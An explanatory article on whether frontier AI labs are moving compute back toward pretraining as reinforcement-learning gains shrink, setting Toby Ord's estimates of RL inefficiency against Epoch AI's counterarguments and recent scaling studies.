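# Are frontier AI labs returning to pretraining as gains from reinforcement learning shrink?

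## Three ways to spend compute, and the shift of 2024 and 2025

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. For years, the companies that build the most capable models, called the frontier labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others), improved them mainly by spending more computation, or "compute", on training. Until 2024, almost all training compute went into one long first stage. Then the labs found they could get large improvements for much less money by combining a later training stage with more time for the finished model to work on each answer, and growth in the first stage seemed to stall. Whether it had stalled for good became one of the main disagreements about where AI was heading.

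Training compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. According to Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes as much compute as training GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, a million times, or running a standard laptop for 30 million years.

### What each kind of compute buys

Pretraining is the first stage. The lab starts with a neural network whose weights, its internal numbers, are random, and feeds it a very large body of text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every position, the network assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The training software then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which is the model before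 any further training.

Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) mentions fashion advice, Ming dynasty politics and Harry Potter fan fiction among the things models learned about without anyone aiming for them, because the training text covered these subjects.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is one part of post-training, which covers everything a lab does to the weights after pretraining. The lab gives the model a task whose result a computer can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or a program that has to pass tests. The model writes out its working, known as a chain of thought, and then an answer. If the checker accepts the answer, training makes that sort of working more likely in future, and if not, less likely. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) credited RL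 with teaching the o1 model to catch its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and switch approach when stuck. But RL gives the model little feedback per token, because each attempt is checked only once and can run to thousands or even millions of tokens, whereas pretraining corrects the model on every token.

Inference compute is the compute a finished model uses to answer each request, and long chains of thought use a lot of it. OpenAI tested o1 at several levels of effort on the 2024 AIME, a 15-problem exam for strong American high-school mathematicians. GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, solved 1.8 problems on average. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 11.1. With 64 attempts and a vote among the answers, it solved 12.5, and with 1,000 attempts and a learned scoring function to choose between them, it solved 13.9. The model's weights were the same for all three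 o1 scores, so the improvement from 11.1 to 13.9 came from more inference compute and, in the last case, a better way of choosing the answer.

A lab pays for pretraining and RL once per model, and for inference at every use. If a model costs $200 million to train, that comes to 20 cents an answer over a billion answers and two cents over ten billion. But if the model needs 30 times as much working to reach a good answer, each answer costs 30 times as much to produce, however many customers there are. This point is central to the philosopher Toby Ord's argument, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, that the new gains are expensive to use. The research group Epoch AI accepts the distinction but doubts that the burden lasts. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls by a factor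 of very roughly five to ten each year.

### Why the compute axis is logarithmic

Charts of AI progress against compute nearly always have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications (1, 10, 100, 1,000) rather than equal additions (1, 2, 3, 4), as on an ordinary axis. Each tenfold step is an order of magnitude.

So a straight rising line on such a chart shows diminishing returns, since each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain but takes ten times as much compute as the last. The industry still considers this a good result because the gains continue. OpenAI published two charts of this kind with o1, one for RL compute and one for thinking time, and accuracy rises steadily in both. More recently, Microsoft AI's (2026) technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 describes an RL system built for "log-linear climbs" over many thousands of training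 steps.

The logarithmic axis also explains why RL looked so cheap in 2024. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models until then had used about 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training, and illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Each tenfold increase in post-training moves the model the same distance to the right on the chart, but the effect on the total cost grows quickly. The first increase raises it from $202 million to $220 million, about 9 percent. The second raises it to $400 million, almost double the original total, and the third to $2.2 billion.

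AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* quotes what Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2025 about low levels of RL spending: "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains." Amodei added that companies were already working to raise RL spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

### Pretraining loss

A released model's benchmark scores reflect everything the lab did to it, so researchers judge the pretraining by pretraining loss, the base model's average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen. Lower is better. This measure is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Sebastian Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) calculates it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results.

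Say the text begins "She put the" and continues "kettle on the", and treat each word as one token.

| Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|
| kettle | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| on | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| the | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Average (the loss) | | 0.77 |

A model that was certain of the right token every time would have a loss of zero. If the model gave the right token a probability of only 0.01, that token would add 4.6 to the sum. If a better model raised the probability of "kettle" from 0.25 to 0.50 and left the other two probabilities unchanged, the loss would fall from 0.77 to 0.54. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely options the model was in effect choosing between at each step. A loss of 0.77 gives a perplexity of about 2.2.

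With logarithms to base 2, the same average is 1.1 bits per token. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that this is the least storage per token into which the text could be compressed using that model's predictions, so pretraining is literally training a compressor. Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, builds on this equivalence in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He holds that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from this process, and proposes the measure as a standard for all developers.

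Loss measures only how well a model predicts text, so a base model with a low loss may still be poor at finishing a task until it has gone through post-training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the score depends on the choice of test text and on the tokenizer, the scheme that cuts text into tokens. In the example above, a tokenizer that split "kettle" in two would have produced a different average from the same sentence. Two loss figures are comparable only when both come from the same text and the developer has adjusted for any difference in tokenizers.

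### From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5

From GPT-1 to GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, OpenAI multiplied its pretraining compute by about a million, or roughly a hundredfold per generation. Each generation had abilities the previous one lacked, but no further hundredfold increase followed GPT-4.

OpenAI's o1-preview came first, in September 2024. OpenAI has never said which base model the o1 series is built on, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compared prices and knowledge cutoffs and guessed GPT-4o. If that is right, the jump from 1.8 to 11.1 problems on the AIME required no new pretraining run. In December 2024 OpenAI showed a successor, o3, which scored higher still.

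GPT-4.5, the big pretraining run people had been waiting for, followed in February 2025 with about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called it the company's largest model and presented pretraining and reasoning as two separate directions in which to scale. The scores in that announcement show why the model impressed some people but disappointed most. It solved 36.7 percent of AIME problems without a long chain of thought, about four times GPT-4o's 9.3 percent, but o3-mini, a small reasoning model, solved 87.3 percent. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, GPT-4.5 scored 38.0 percent and o3-mini 61.0 percent. GPT-4.5 did better on SWE-Lancer Diamond, which consists of freelance programming jobs, scoring 32.6 percent to o3-mini's 10.8 percent, so its broader knowledge still helped on some tasks.

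GPT-4.5 was also slow and expensive to run, and each output token cost about 15 times as much as GPT-4o's. OpenAI said at launch that it might withdraw the model from its API, the service developers use to build on its models, and in April 2025 it said that it would. That month it also released o3, which was probably built on a smaller base model than GPT-4.5.

Many observers then expected GPT-5 to combine large-scale pretraining with heavy post-training. The AI Futures Project forecast a base model about the size of GPT-4.5 plus heavy post-training, for a total of around 10^27 FLOP. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* described the model as a system that switches between quick answers and longer reasoning as needed. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If so, the forecast was wrong, and GPT-5 was the first GPT model to use less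 training compute than its predecessor.

That estimate covers only the final training run, which produces the released model. If earlier experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 did, because OpenAI's spending on research compute grew. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that this spending was about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025.

It is hard to say how much each source contributed to progress in this period. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up on three of its four measures at about the time reasoning models appeared, but heavier RL, longer chains of thought and more inference compute all arrived within the same few months. The fourth measure, a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, possibly because RL training had not focused on that sort of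 work.

### The allocation explanation and its rivals

According to the allocation explanation, pretraining still improved models, but it stopped growing because labs got larger gains from spending the same money on RL and inference. Epoch AI gives the fullest version of this argument. It roughly estimates that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute and cost about a hundredth as much, and that the new methods let a lab cut pretraining by a factor of ten and still reach the same performance. On the illustrative figures above, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of improved post-training would match the old $202 million model.

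Epoch AI argues that OpenAI didn't have time to apply the new methods to GPT-4.5. RL on a larger model needs more experiments, and each experiment costs more. Good training tasks were also scarce, and Anthropic was beating OpenAI at coding. To ship by August, OpenAI had to use a smaller model with as much RL as it could manage.

One of three rival explanations is that the returns to pretraining fell, so bigger runs were no longer worth their price. Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) reported this as fact at the time. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, drew the opposite conclusion from the same model in The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*, and some evidence supports Chen. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* fits a line through the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of eight Llama 3 models, and finds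 GPT-4.5 on or above that line. Meta released the eight models within eight months of 2024, so better methods can explain little of the difference between them. Still, this comparison judges an OpenAI model by a trend drawn only from Meta's models.

Another rival explanation is that labs did attempt larger runs, but faulty methods or engineering left them with little worth releasing. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5, which fits this explanation. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, might fit too, since it had an enormous training budget but was not clearly better than smaller competitors.

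The last rival explanation is that the labs were waiting for data centres big enough for the next step. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and that a 10^27 FLOP run would have used at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for months. This overlaps with the allocation explanation, since a lab with chips to spare would not have had to choose between uses.

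The four explanations lead to different predictions about what should have happened next. If allocation fully explains the slowdown, pretraining should grow again once RL makes up a large part of training spending and is no longer the cheaper way to improve models, and the bigger base models should be about as much better as the old trend implies. If returns to pretraining had fallen, more chips would not help. If failed runs were the problem, pretraining should recover as methods improve, possibly without much more compute. If hardware was the problem, it should recover as new data centres open.

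The record of 2026 can help answer two questions. The first is whether the gains from RL are running out, as one would expect if Ord is right that it takes about 10,000 times more RL compute to match what 100 times more inference provides. The second is whether pretraining is growing again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) raises this question by finding, from OpenAI's own figures, that pretraining loss has fallen seven times faster since early 2026.

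## The case that cheap gains from reinforcement learning run out

Toby Ord made this case in a series of essays in 2025. He first estimated the most a model could learn from each RL attempt, and this estimate is the reason to suspect that RL is an inefficient way to learn. He then used OpenAI's own charts to measure how much its models had improved, and this is the stronger evidence.

### One bit per attempt

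Researchers measure information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord starts by counting the bits in pretraining. GPT-3 picked each token from a list of about 50,000, and GPT-4 from about 100,000. An untrained model gains about 16 bits from seeing the next token, because 16 yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one item among roughly 65,000. The gain falls to about 11 bits once the model has learned which tokens are common, and to about 3 once it can also use the context.

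Ord checks the last figure against GPT-4, which he assumes has about 10^12 weights, enough to store about 3×10^13 bits. It trained on about 10^13 tokens, so it has about 3 bits of storage per token. The match surprised him, and he guesses that the information the model fails to learn and the storage it leaves unused happen to cancel out.

In RL, the checker returns only a pass or fail for each attempt, which carries at most one bit of information. The result carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. As the success rate rises further, the result becomes more predictable and carries less information, averaging 0.47 bits at 90 percent and 0.08 at 99 percent. The model has to write out a whole chain of thought to get each result.

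Labs rarely publish how long these chains are, so Ord uses the figures that are public. The first version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that scored about as well as o1, used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, and a later version used 23,000. For longer tasks, he uses data from METR, a research group that measures how long a job AI agents can finish. METR allowed o3 about 16 million tokens per task, counting both input and output, and o3 succeeded half the time on jobs that take a person about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that a million of those tokens were output.

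Dividing 3 bits per pretraining token by the RL figure gives the gap:

| RL attempt | Tokens written | Most bits per token | Pretraining's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chain, as at the start of R1's training | 500 | 0.002 | 1,500 times |
| Long maths problem | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 30,000 times |
| Long agent task | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 3,000,000 times |

Ord rounds this to a range of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The comparison assumes that processing a token takes about the same compute in either kind of training.

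These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord gives two caveats. First, a lab can award partial credit. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though he doubts that a model would extract more than a few. Second, some bits are more useful than others. Whether a program works is nearly always useful to know, while much of pretraining goes into learning things like the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. A millionfold gap in bits could therefore be a much smaller gap in usefulness, and nobody has a way to convert one into the other.

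Ord also has to explain why RL plainly worked in 2025. His best guess is that it teaches a narrow set of skills very well. DeepMind's game-playing programs became superhuman at the games they trained on, but practice on one Atari game usually made a program worse at learning another, and its Go agent could not have beaten a child at tic-tac-toe. He therefore expected models to keep improving on the subjects labs trained them for, but to develop fewer abilities that nobody had aimed for. He calls this a hypothesis and offers no measurement of it.

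### Half the slope

The stronger evidence is in the two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots accuracy on the AIME against RL compute, and the other plots it against inference compute. Ord analysed them in an October 2025 essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, and in a November paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*. OpenAI originally left the numbers off the compute axes, but the paper reproduces a later version that includes them. Each axis covers a factor of about 100.

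Over that range, more inference raised o1's score from roughly 20 percent to 80 percent, while more RL raised it from about 33 percent to 66 percent. Each tenfold increase in inference therefore added about 30 percentage points, and each tenfold increase in RL added about 16. Ord rounds this to half the slope, which means RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Going from 20 to 80 percent takes two tenfold increases in inference (100 times as much) but four in RL (10,000 times as much).

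The multiple is sensitive to rounding. Using exactly 33 and 66 percent gives 3.6 tenfold steps, or about 4,300 times. That is still a large multiple for the gain, but a small error in reading a slope produces a large error in the multiple.

Other results support the inference half of the comparison. Ord found almost the same slope for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, on another version of AIME, and a similar slope for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The pattern doesn't always hold, and some models stop improving well before 80 percent.

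The evidence for the RL half comes only from OpenAI. Ord's best check is a chart from the o3 launch video, which follows o1 through three tenfold increases in compute and o3 through one more. Accuracy on a version of AIME rises from about 26 percent to 88 percent, or about 15 points per tenfold increase, which is close to his estimate. The presenters did not say what kind of compute the axis measured, but Josh You of Epoch AI argues in *How far can reasoning models scale?* that it was almost certainly RL compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart used 10,000 times less compute than o3 and still scored about 25 percent, which would be very unlikely if the axis measured total training compute.

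OpenAI (2025) considered the same trend good news, writing in its o3 announcement that RL follows the "more compute = better performance" pattern of GPT pretraining, with clear gains from another tenfold increase in compute. The chart is consistent with both readings because scores kept rising in a straight line, but the line was about half as steep as the one for inference.

Ord also tests this by comparing whole models. If ten times more RL improves a model as much as three times more inference, o3 should match o1 with about a third of the tokens. Ord finds that it does, on OpenAI's own chart of performance against tokens. GPT-5 likewise matches o3 with about a third of the tokens on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.

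The GPT-5 comparison is the weaker of the two because OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1 but gave no such figure for GPT-5. Ord says only that the result would fit another tenfold increase, so he is inferring the increase from the result, when a proper test would need that figure beforehand. Both comparisons also credit RL with every other improvement OpenAI made between releases, which, if anything, makes RL look better than it was.

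No lab besides OpenAI has published comparable curves. Ord argues that the others cannot be getting much better returns, since their models perform about as well as OpenAI's. Epoch AI has replied that the data are limited and that better algorithms can change the slope.

### From there to a million

Ord then estimates how much RL it would take to match a full GPT generation, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times more pretraining. OpenAI's charts compare RL only with inference, so he also uses an estimate from work that predates reasoning models, which found that 100 times more pretraining improves performance roughly as much as 1,000 times more inference. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so the three tenfold increases in inference become six in RL. Matching a GPT generation would therefore need 1,000,000 times more RL, which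 Ord calls "breathtakingly inefficient".

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) is one source for the borrowed rate. Jones trained about 200 small neural networks to play Hex, a game where two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The networks learned by playing against themselves, using a search that looks ahead through possible moves. Jones could use more compute to train a network or to let a trained one search further before each move. On a 9-by-9 board, ten times more training compute made up for about 15 times less search.

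This rate is more favourable than Ord's. If it held over two steps, 100 times more training would be equivalent to 225 times more inference, well short of 1,000.

The other source is a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI, who looked at several ways of trading one kind of compute for the other. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) sums up the two works as a range, in which a tenfold increase in inference is worth between half a tenfold step and a full tenfold step of pretraining. Ord suggests 0.7 as a rule of thumb. The final answer depends heavily on the true value within that range, because the calculation doubles the number of steps.

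| Exchange rate | Inference needed to match 100 times more pretraining | RL needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times inference = 10 times pretraining (top of the range) | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 15 times inference = 10 times pretraining (Jones) | 225 times | about 50,000 times |
| Rate in Ord's estimate | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| 100 times inference = 10 times pretraining (bottom of the range) | 10,000 times | 100,000,000 times |

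A comparison of language models gives a result close to the one for Hex. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, compares how many tokens models need to score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. This is one score on one test, but it is more relevant here than the Hex result because it comes from language models.

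The figure of a million is the least certain part of Ord's case, and 50,000 is equally defensible. Ord himself put the requirement at 100,000 times current total training compute in the online discussion of his essay, *How well does RL scale?* (2025).

Ord had written that RL's poor scaling "fits with" its lack of information per token. A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that a fixed disadvantage cannot produce a shallower slope. If RL needs 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to deliver the same information, its line on the chart sits four orders of magnitude further to the right but climbs just as steeply. For the slope to be shallower, the model has to learn less from each unit of RL compute as training goes on.

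Ord accepted this and suggested a partial explanation. DeepSeek's paper on R1 shows the model's attempts growing steadily during RL, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times more compute gives only 10 times more steps. That would make RL's slope half of pretraining's, but Ord estimates a third, since he has RL needing six tenfold increases in compute where pretraining needs two.

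The commenter guessed that the true slope is between half and two-thirds of pretraining's. If so, a GPT-sized step would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL, far less than a million but still far more than 100.

### What the next tenfold costs

These multiples mattered little while RL was a tiny share of training costs, as in Epoch AI's example of a model with a $200 million pretraining run. Ord makes the same calculation for the step from o1 to o3. If RL went from 1 percent of the cost of pretraining to 10 percent, OpenAI spent about 9 percent more on training for a gain that would otherwise have required tripling the cost of every answer.

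If RL initially costs a fraction r as much as pretraining, spending ten times as much on RL multiplies the total training cost by (1 + 10r) / (1 + r).

| RL cost before the increase, relative to pretraining | Total training bill after ten times more RL |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.1 times |
| 10 percent | 1.8 times |
| Equal | 5.5 times |
| Ten times | 9.2 times |

If Ord's straight line continues, the model's ability improves by the same amount in every row. Only the cost changes, and it changes most around the point where RL catches up with pretraining.

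In the July 2025 launch video for Grok 4, xAI showed a chart in which RL used about as much compute as pretraining. The written announcement, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), describes RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips, with over ten times more compute than before. The company reported smooth gains throughout and said new methods had made its training six times more efficient. It also credited a large data-collection effort, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from compute.

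Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train, but warns that xAI's statements are often vague. If half of that went on RL, another tenfold increase in RL would have raised the total to about $2.7 billion, and a hundredfold increase to about $25 billion. Matching the gain from one GPT generation would have taken a millionfold increase at Ord's rate, costing about $245 trillion. Even the 50,000-fold increase that follows from the Hex result would have cost about $12 trillion. Ord calculates that for the millionfold increase, xAI would have to replace each chip in its data centre with five data centres of the same size, and then use five years of the world's electricity.

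The conclusion that RL alone cannot deliver another GPT-sized step therefore holds even if the estimate is much too high. The cost would fall to a level a company might one day pay, around $250 billion, only if the true figure were something like the commenter's lower one of 1,000 times.

Ord's numbers make smaller increases in RL look more worthwhile than his conclusion suggests. If RL already costs as much as pretraining, doing ten times more of it adds 4.5 times the previous total training cost. Getting the same gain from inference uses three times the compute on every answer, which adds twice the original cost of running the model. RL is therefore cheaper for any lab that expects to spend more than about 2.25 times as much on running a model as it has already spent on training it. Ord notes that the leading companies already spent more on running models than on training them, but he doesn't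 say how much more.

Ord did not expect the cheap gains to stop at once. He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity by late 2025. In his essay, he allowed for one more jump in reasoning ability from a further tenfold increase in RL, and called that "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". In a paper a month later, he allowed for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more RL.

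### Epoch AI's argument from growth rates

Josh You's *How far can reasoning models scale?* had reached a similar conclusion earlier in 2025 without estimating how much RL improves models. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1, with ten times the RL compute. The article points out that RL compute can grow this fast only while it is a small share of training compute. A lab can move chips to RL from other work, but once RL takes up most of the training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total, which was growing about fourfold a year.

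When that would happen depended on how much compute labs were already using for RL, and little information was available. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek-R1's RL stage took about 6×10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million, roughly 20 percent as much as pretraining its base model. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 10^23 FLOP for RL, under 1 percent of its base model's pretraining compute. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 10^20 FLOP, under 0.01 percent. All three scored well on benchmarks, but Nvidia and Microsoft had first trained their models on worked examples generated by other companies' reasoning models, so they needed less RL.

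The largest training runs of the time used more than 10^26 FLOP. If RL compute had started at R1's level and grown tenfold every three to five months, it would have caught up in roughly 8 to 15 months, allowing for growth in the largest runs. You's forecast was that the two would meet by 2026. xAI says its own RL compute caught up in July 2025.

The R1 estimate also matters for Ord's calculation. If o1's RL cost was closer to 20 percent of pretraining than to 1 percent, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplied the total training cost by about 2.5, and the early gains cost more than Ord supposed. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which figure is more accurate.

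In the slowdown You describes, RL compute goes from growing tenfold every four months, or a thousandfold a year, to growing fourfold a year after the crossover. On Ord's exchange rate, a year of RL growth goes from being worth about 32 times as much inference to about twice as much. You's own conclusion was milder, that progress in reasoning models may slow down. He gave reasons why it could slow even sooner, such as a shortage of good problems to train on and the cost of the experiments that come before a final run. He also allowed that most of the progress so far might have come from better data and algorithms, in which case it could continue after compute growth had slowed.

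### What Ord expected to happen next

Ord forecast that inference would be the main form of scaling left, partly because he thinks RL's main effect had been to make more inference worth paying for. In his paper, he compares Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 3.6, the model it was probably built from. At the same number of tokens, the older model falls only slightly below the newer one's trend line. Most of the improvement came from Sonnet 3.7's ability to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer.

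Ord did not think inference could grow without limit either. In the discussion of *How well does RL scale?*, he considered an ordinary subscriber who pays a little under a dollar a day. A GPT-sized improvement from inference alone would take about 1,000 times more compute per question, which would raise the cost to roughly $1,000 a day. He thought most people would not pay more than about $10 a day any time soon. That leaves room for one tenfold increase, after which inference per question could grow only as fast as computing gets cheaper, about threefold a year. Some businesses might pay 100 times more for a better coding model, but he was sceptical of that too.

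Readers took several claims from the essay that are stronger than the ones Ord defends. In the discussion, he said that labs would keep using RL. He does expect AI progress to slow down, but he calls this a secondary claim because automated research or a collapse in funding could matter more in either direction. His main claim is that additional compute would contribute less to progress than it used to, unless a new way of scaling appeared or a breakthrough rescued the existing one. He also conceded that a line in his conclusion, about losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence, came across more strongly than he had intended.

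Ord's forecast did not include a return to pretraining. His argument started from the premise that rapid growth in pretraining had ended, and he thought labs no longer had any effective way to scale up by spending more on one-off training. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, written in early 2025, he had suggested that the obstacle might be a shortage of good text, and that labs could use reasoning models to write better training data. For example, a model could produce many proofs and programs, and the lab could keep only those that passed a check. If that worked, he wrote, pretraining could start growing again. He presented this as one possibility among several, and his essays on RL later that year do not mention it.

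## The case that reinforcement learning still has room

Epoch AI published a reply to Ord in February 2026. It accepted much of his analysis, including that adding inference is often a cheaper way to improve performance than adding RL when a model can already solve a task with enough inference compute. It disagreed about how long the extra cost of long answers lasts, and it thought Ord's slope for RL was too uncertain to support his conclusion.

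### How fast long answers get cheaper

The price of a given result falls over time. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems. In April 2025, o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, used about 43 million output tokens at high effort to score roughly 27 percent. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at low effort with about 5 million. It used 8.6 times fewer tokens, but each one cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three. A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range of five to ten.

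The price of a given task is falling for several reasons at once. Developers train small models on reasoning written by larger ones, which is called distillation. Better software and newer chips make each token cheaper to produce. Models also learn to reason more briefly, as Claude did between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Epoch AI describes a hypothetical task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it. Its price would fall to between $5,000 and $10,000 after one year, and to between $500 and $2,000 after two.

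In Ord's example, a subscriber would have to pay about $1,000 a day for a GPT-sized improvement from inference alone. If prices fall threefold a year, as Ord assumed, it would take more than six years for that price to fall back to $1 a day. At Epoch AI's faster rates, it would take three to a little over four years.

Ord's rate, however, covers only cheaper computing, while Epoch AI's also includes better models. GPT-5.2 probably needs fewer tokens than o4-mini partly because OpenAI did more RL in between. Ord already counts this kind of token reduction as a return on RL when he notes that GPT-5 matched o3 with a third of the tokens. Adding Epoch AI's price trend to Ord's estimate of the return on RL therefore counts some of the same progress twice.

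Epoch AI lists reasons why the fall in prices might slow. A model probably has to be above some minimum size to be a good general agent, however it was trained. Heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do unusually well on benchmarks, so the price of real work may be falling more slowly than the price of a given benchmark score. The trend also doesn't help with the newest model's new abilities, which always start at their highest price.

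### A better method and a steeper curve

Epoch AI objected that Ord estimated his slope from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Ord's November paper has those numbers, but still only a few points.

Epoch AI also argues that a slope measured on o1 reflects OpenAI's 2024 methods. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of training costs. Labs have probably improved it a lot since, largely by building better and more varied training tasks. As evidence that methods matter, Epoch AI cites a study in which performance rose more than twice as steeply with a recipe called ScaleRL as with GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1.

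Ord's estimates of how much more RL is needed would fall sharply if the slope were twice as steep. If ten times more RL added 32 percentage points on the AIME instead of 16, going from 20 to 80 percent would take less than 100 times more RL instead of 10,000 times more. Matching a GPT generation would take about 1,000 times more RL instead of a million times more.

Whether frontier labs got any such improvement depends on how far the ScaleRL result applies to them. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on experiments with a small model of 8 billion weights. They trained it repeatedly on about 52,000 maths problems with checkable answers. Every 100 training steps, they tested it on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each.

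Khatri and colleagues compared design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, then combined the best ones into ScaleRL. To check that each choice helped, they removed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. They then trained a single model for 100,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek used about the same number of hours, on older chips, for R1-Zero, a sister model of R1 trained with RL alone. Khatri and colleagues estimate that R1-Zero's RL training used 3.75 percent as much compute as its pretraining, which is closer to Ord's figure of 1 percent for early RL than to Epoch AI's 20 percent for R1.

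The accuracy curves were S-shaped on a logarithmic axis. Progress is slow at first, then fast, then it levels off at a ceiling. If C is the RL compute spent so far and C_mid is the amount that gives half the possible gain, the share of the gain achieved is

1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where B sets how steep the curve is. For ScaleRL, B was about 2.

| RL compute, relative to C_mid | Share of the possible gain when B = 2 |
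|---|---|
| One tenth | 1 percent |
| One third | 10 percent |
| Equal | 50 percent |
| Three times | 90 percent |
| Ten times | 99 percent |

Most of the gain comes within a tenfold increase in compute. The curve looks straight in the middle of that range, so a chart covering only the middle doesn't show where the ceiling is. The study therefore supports Epoch AI on the slope but is less encouraging about how long the gains will continue. Ord assumed that OpenAI's straight line would continue, whereas Khatri and colleagues found that the curve flattens for a fixed model practising on a fixed set of problems.

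Mundane fixes sometimes raised the ceiling. During RL, one group of chips generates the model's attempts while another updates its weights, and small rounding differences between the two can disrupt training. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 percent to 61 percent in an early version of the recipe, but made little difference once the other improvements were in place. A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, had a much higher ceiling and beat the small model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute.

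These results may not apply to frontier runs. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of the longest run and correctly predicted the second half, but that tests the formula over only one doubling of compute, while Ord's argument is about factors of thousands. The held-back problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Nearly all the experiments were on maths, with one that added code, and none involved agents using tools on long tasks. The researchers also kept pretraining fixed and left its interaction with reinforcement learning to future work.

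### What the 2026 experiments add

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied how pretraining and RL interact, using chess because it takes little compute and a computer can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, taught them to write out candidate lines of play before choosing a move, and then ran RL on puzzles, rewarding a model only if it got every move of the solution right. The main comparison covered 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

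Until the models could solve nearly all the puzzles, each tenfold increase in RL compute added about the same amount to their success rate, as on OpenAI's charts. Models that had seen more games in pretraining gained more from each increase, and pretraining loss predicted their ranking after RL almost perfectly. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a language model with a billion weights on mathematical text, stopping at 14 points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens.

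If this holds for large models, the slope Ord took from o1 applies only to o1's base model, and a better base model would have a steeper one. Labs would then get more from RL by also doing more pretraining.

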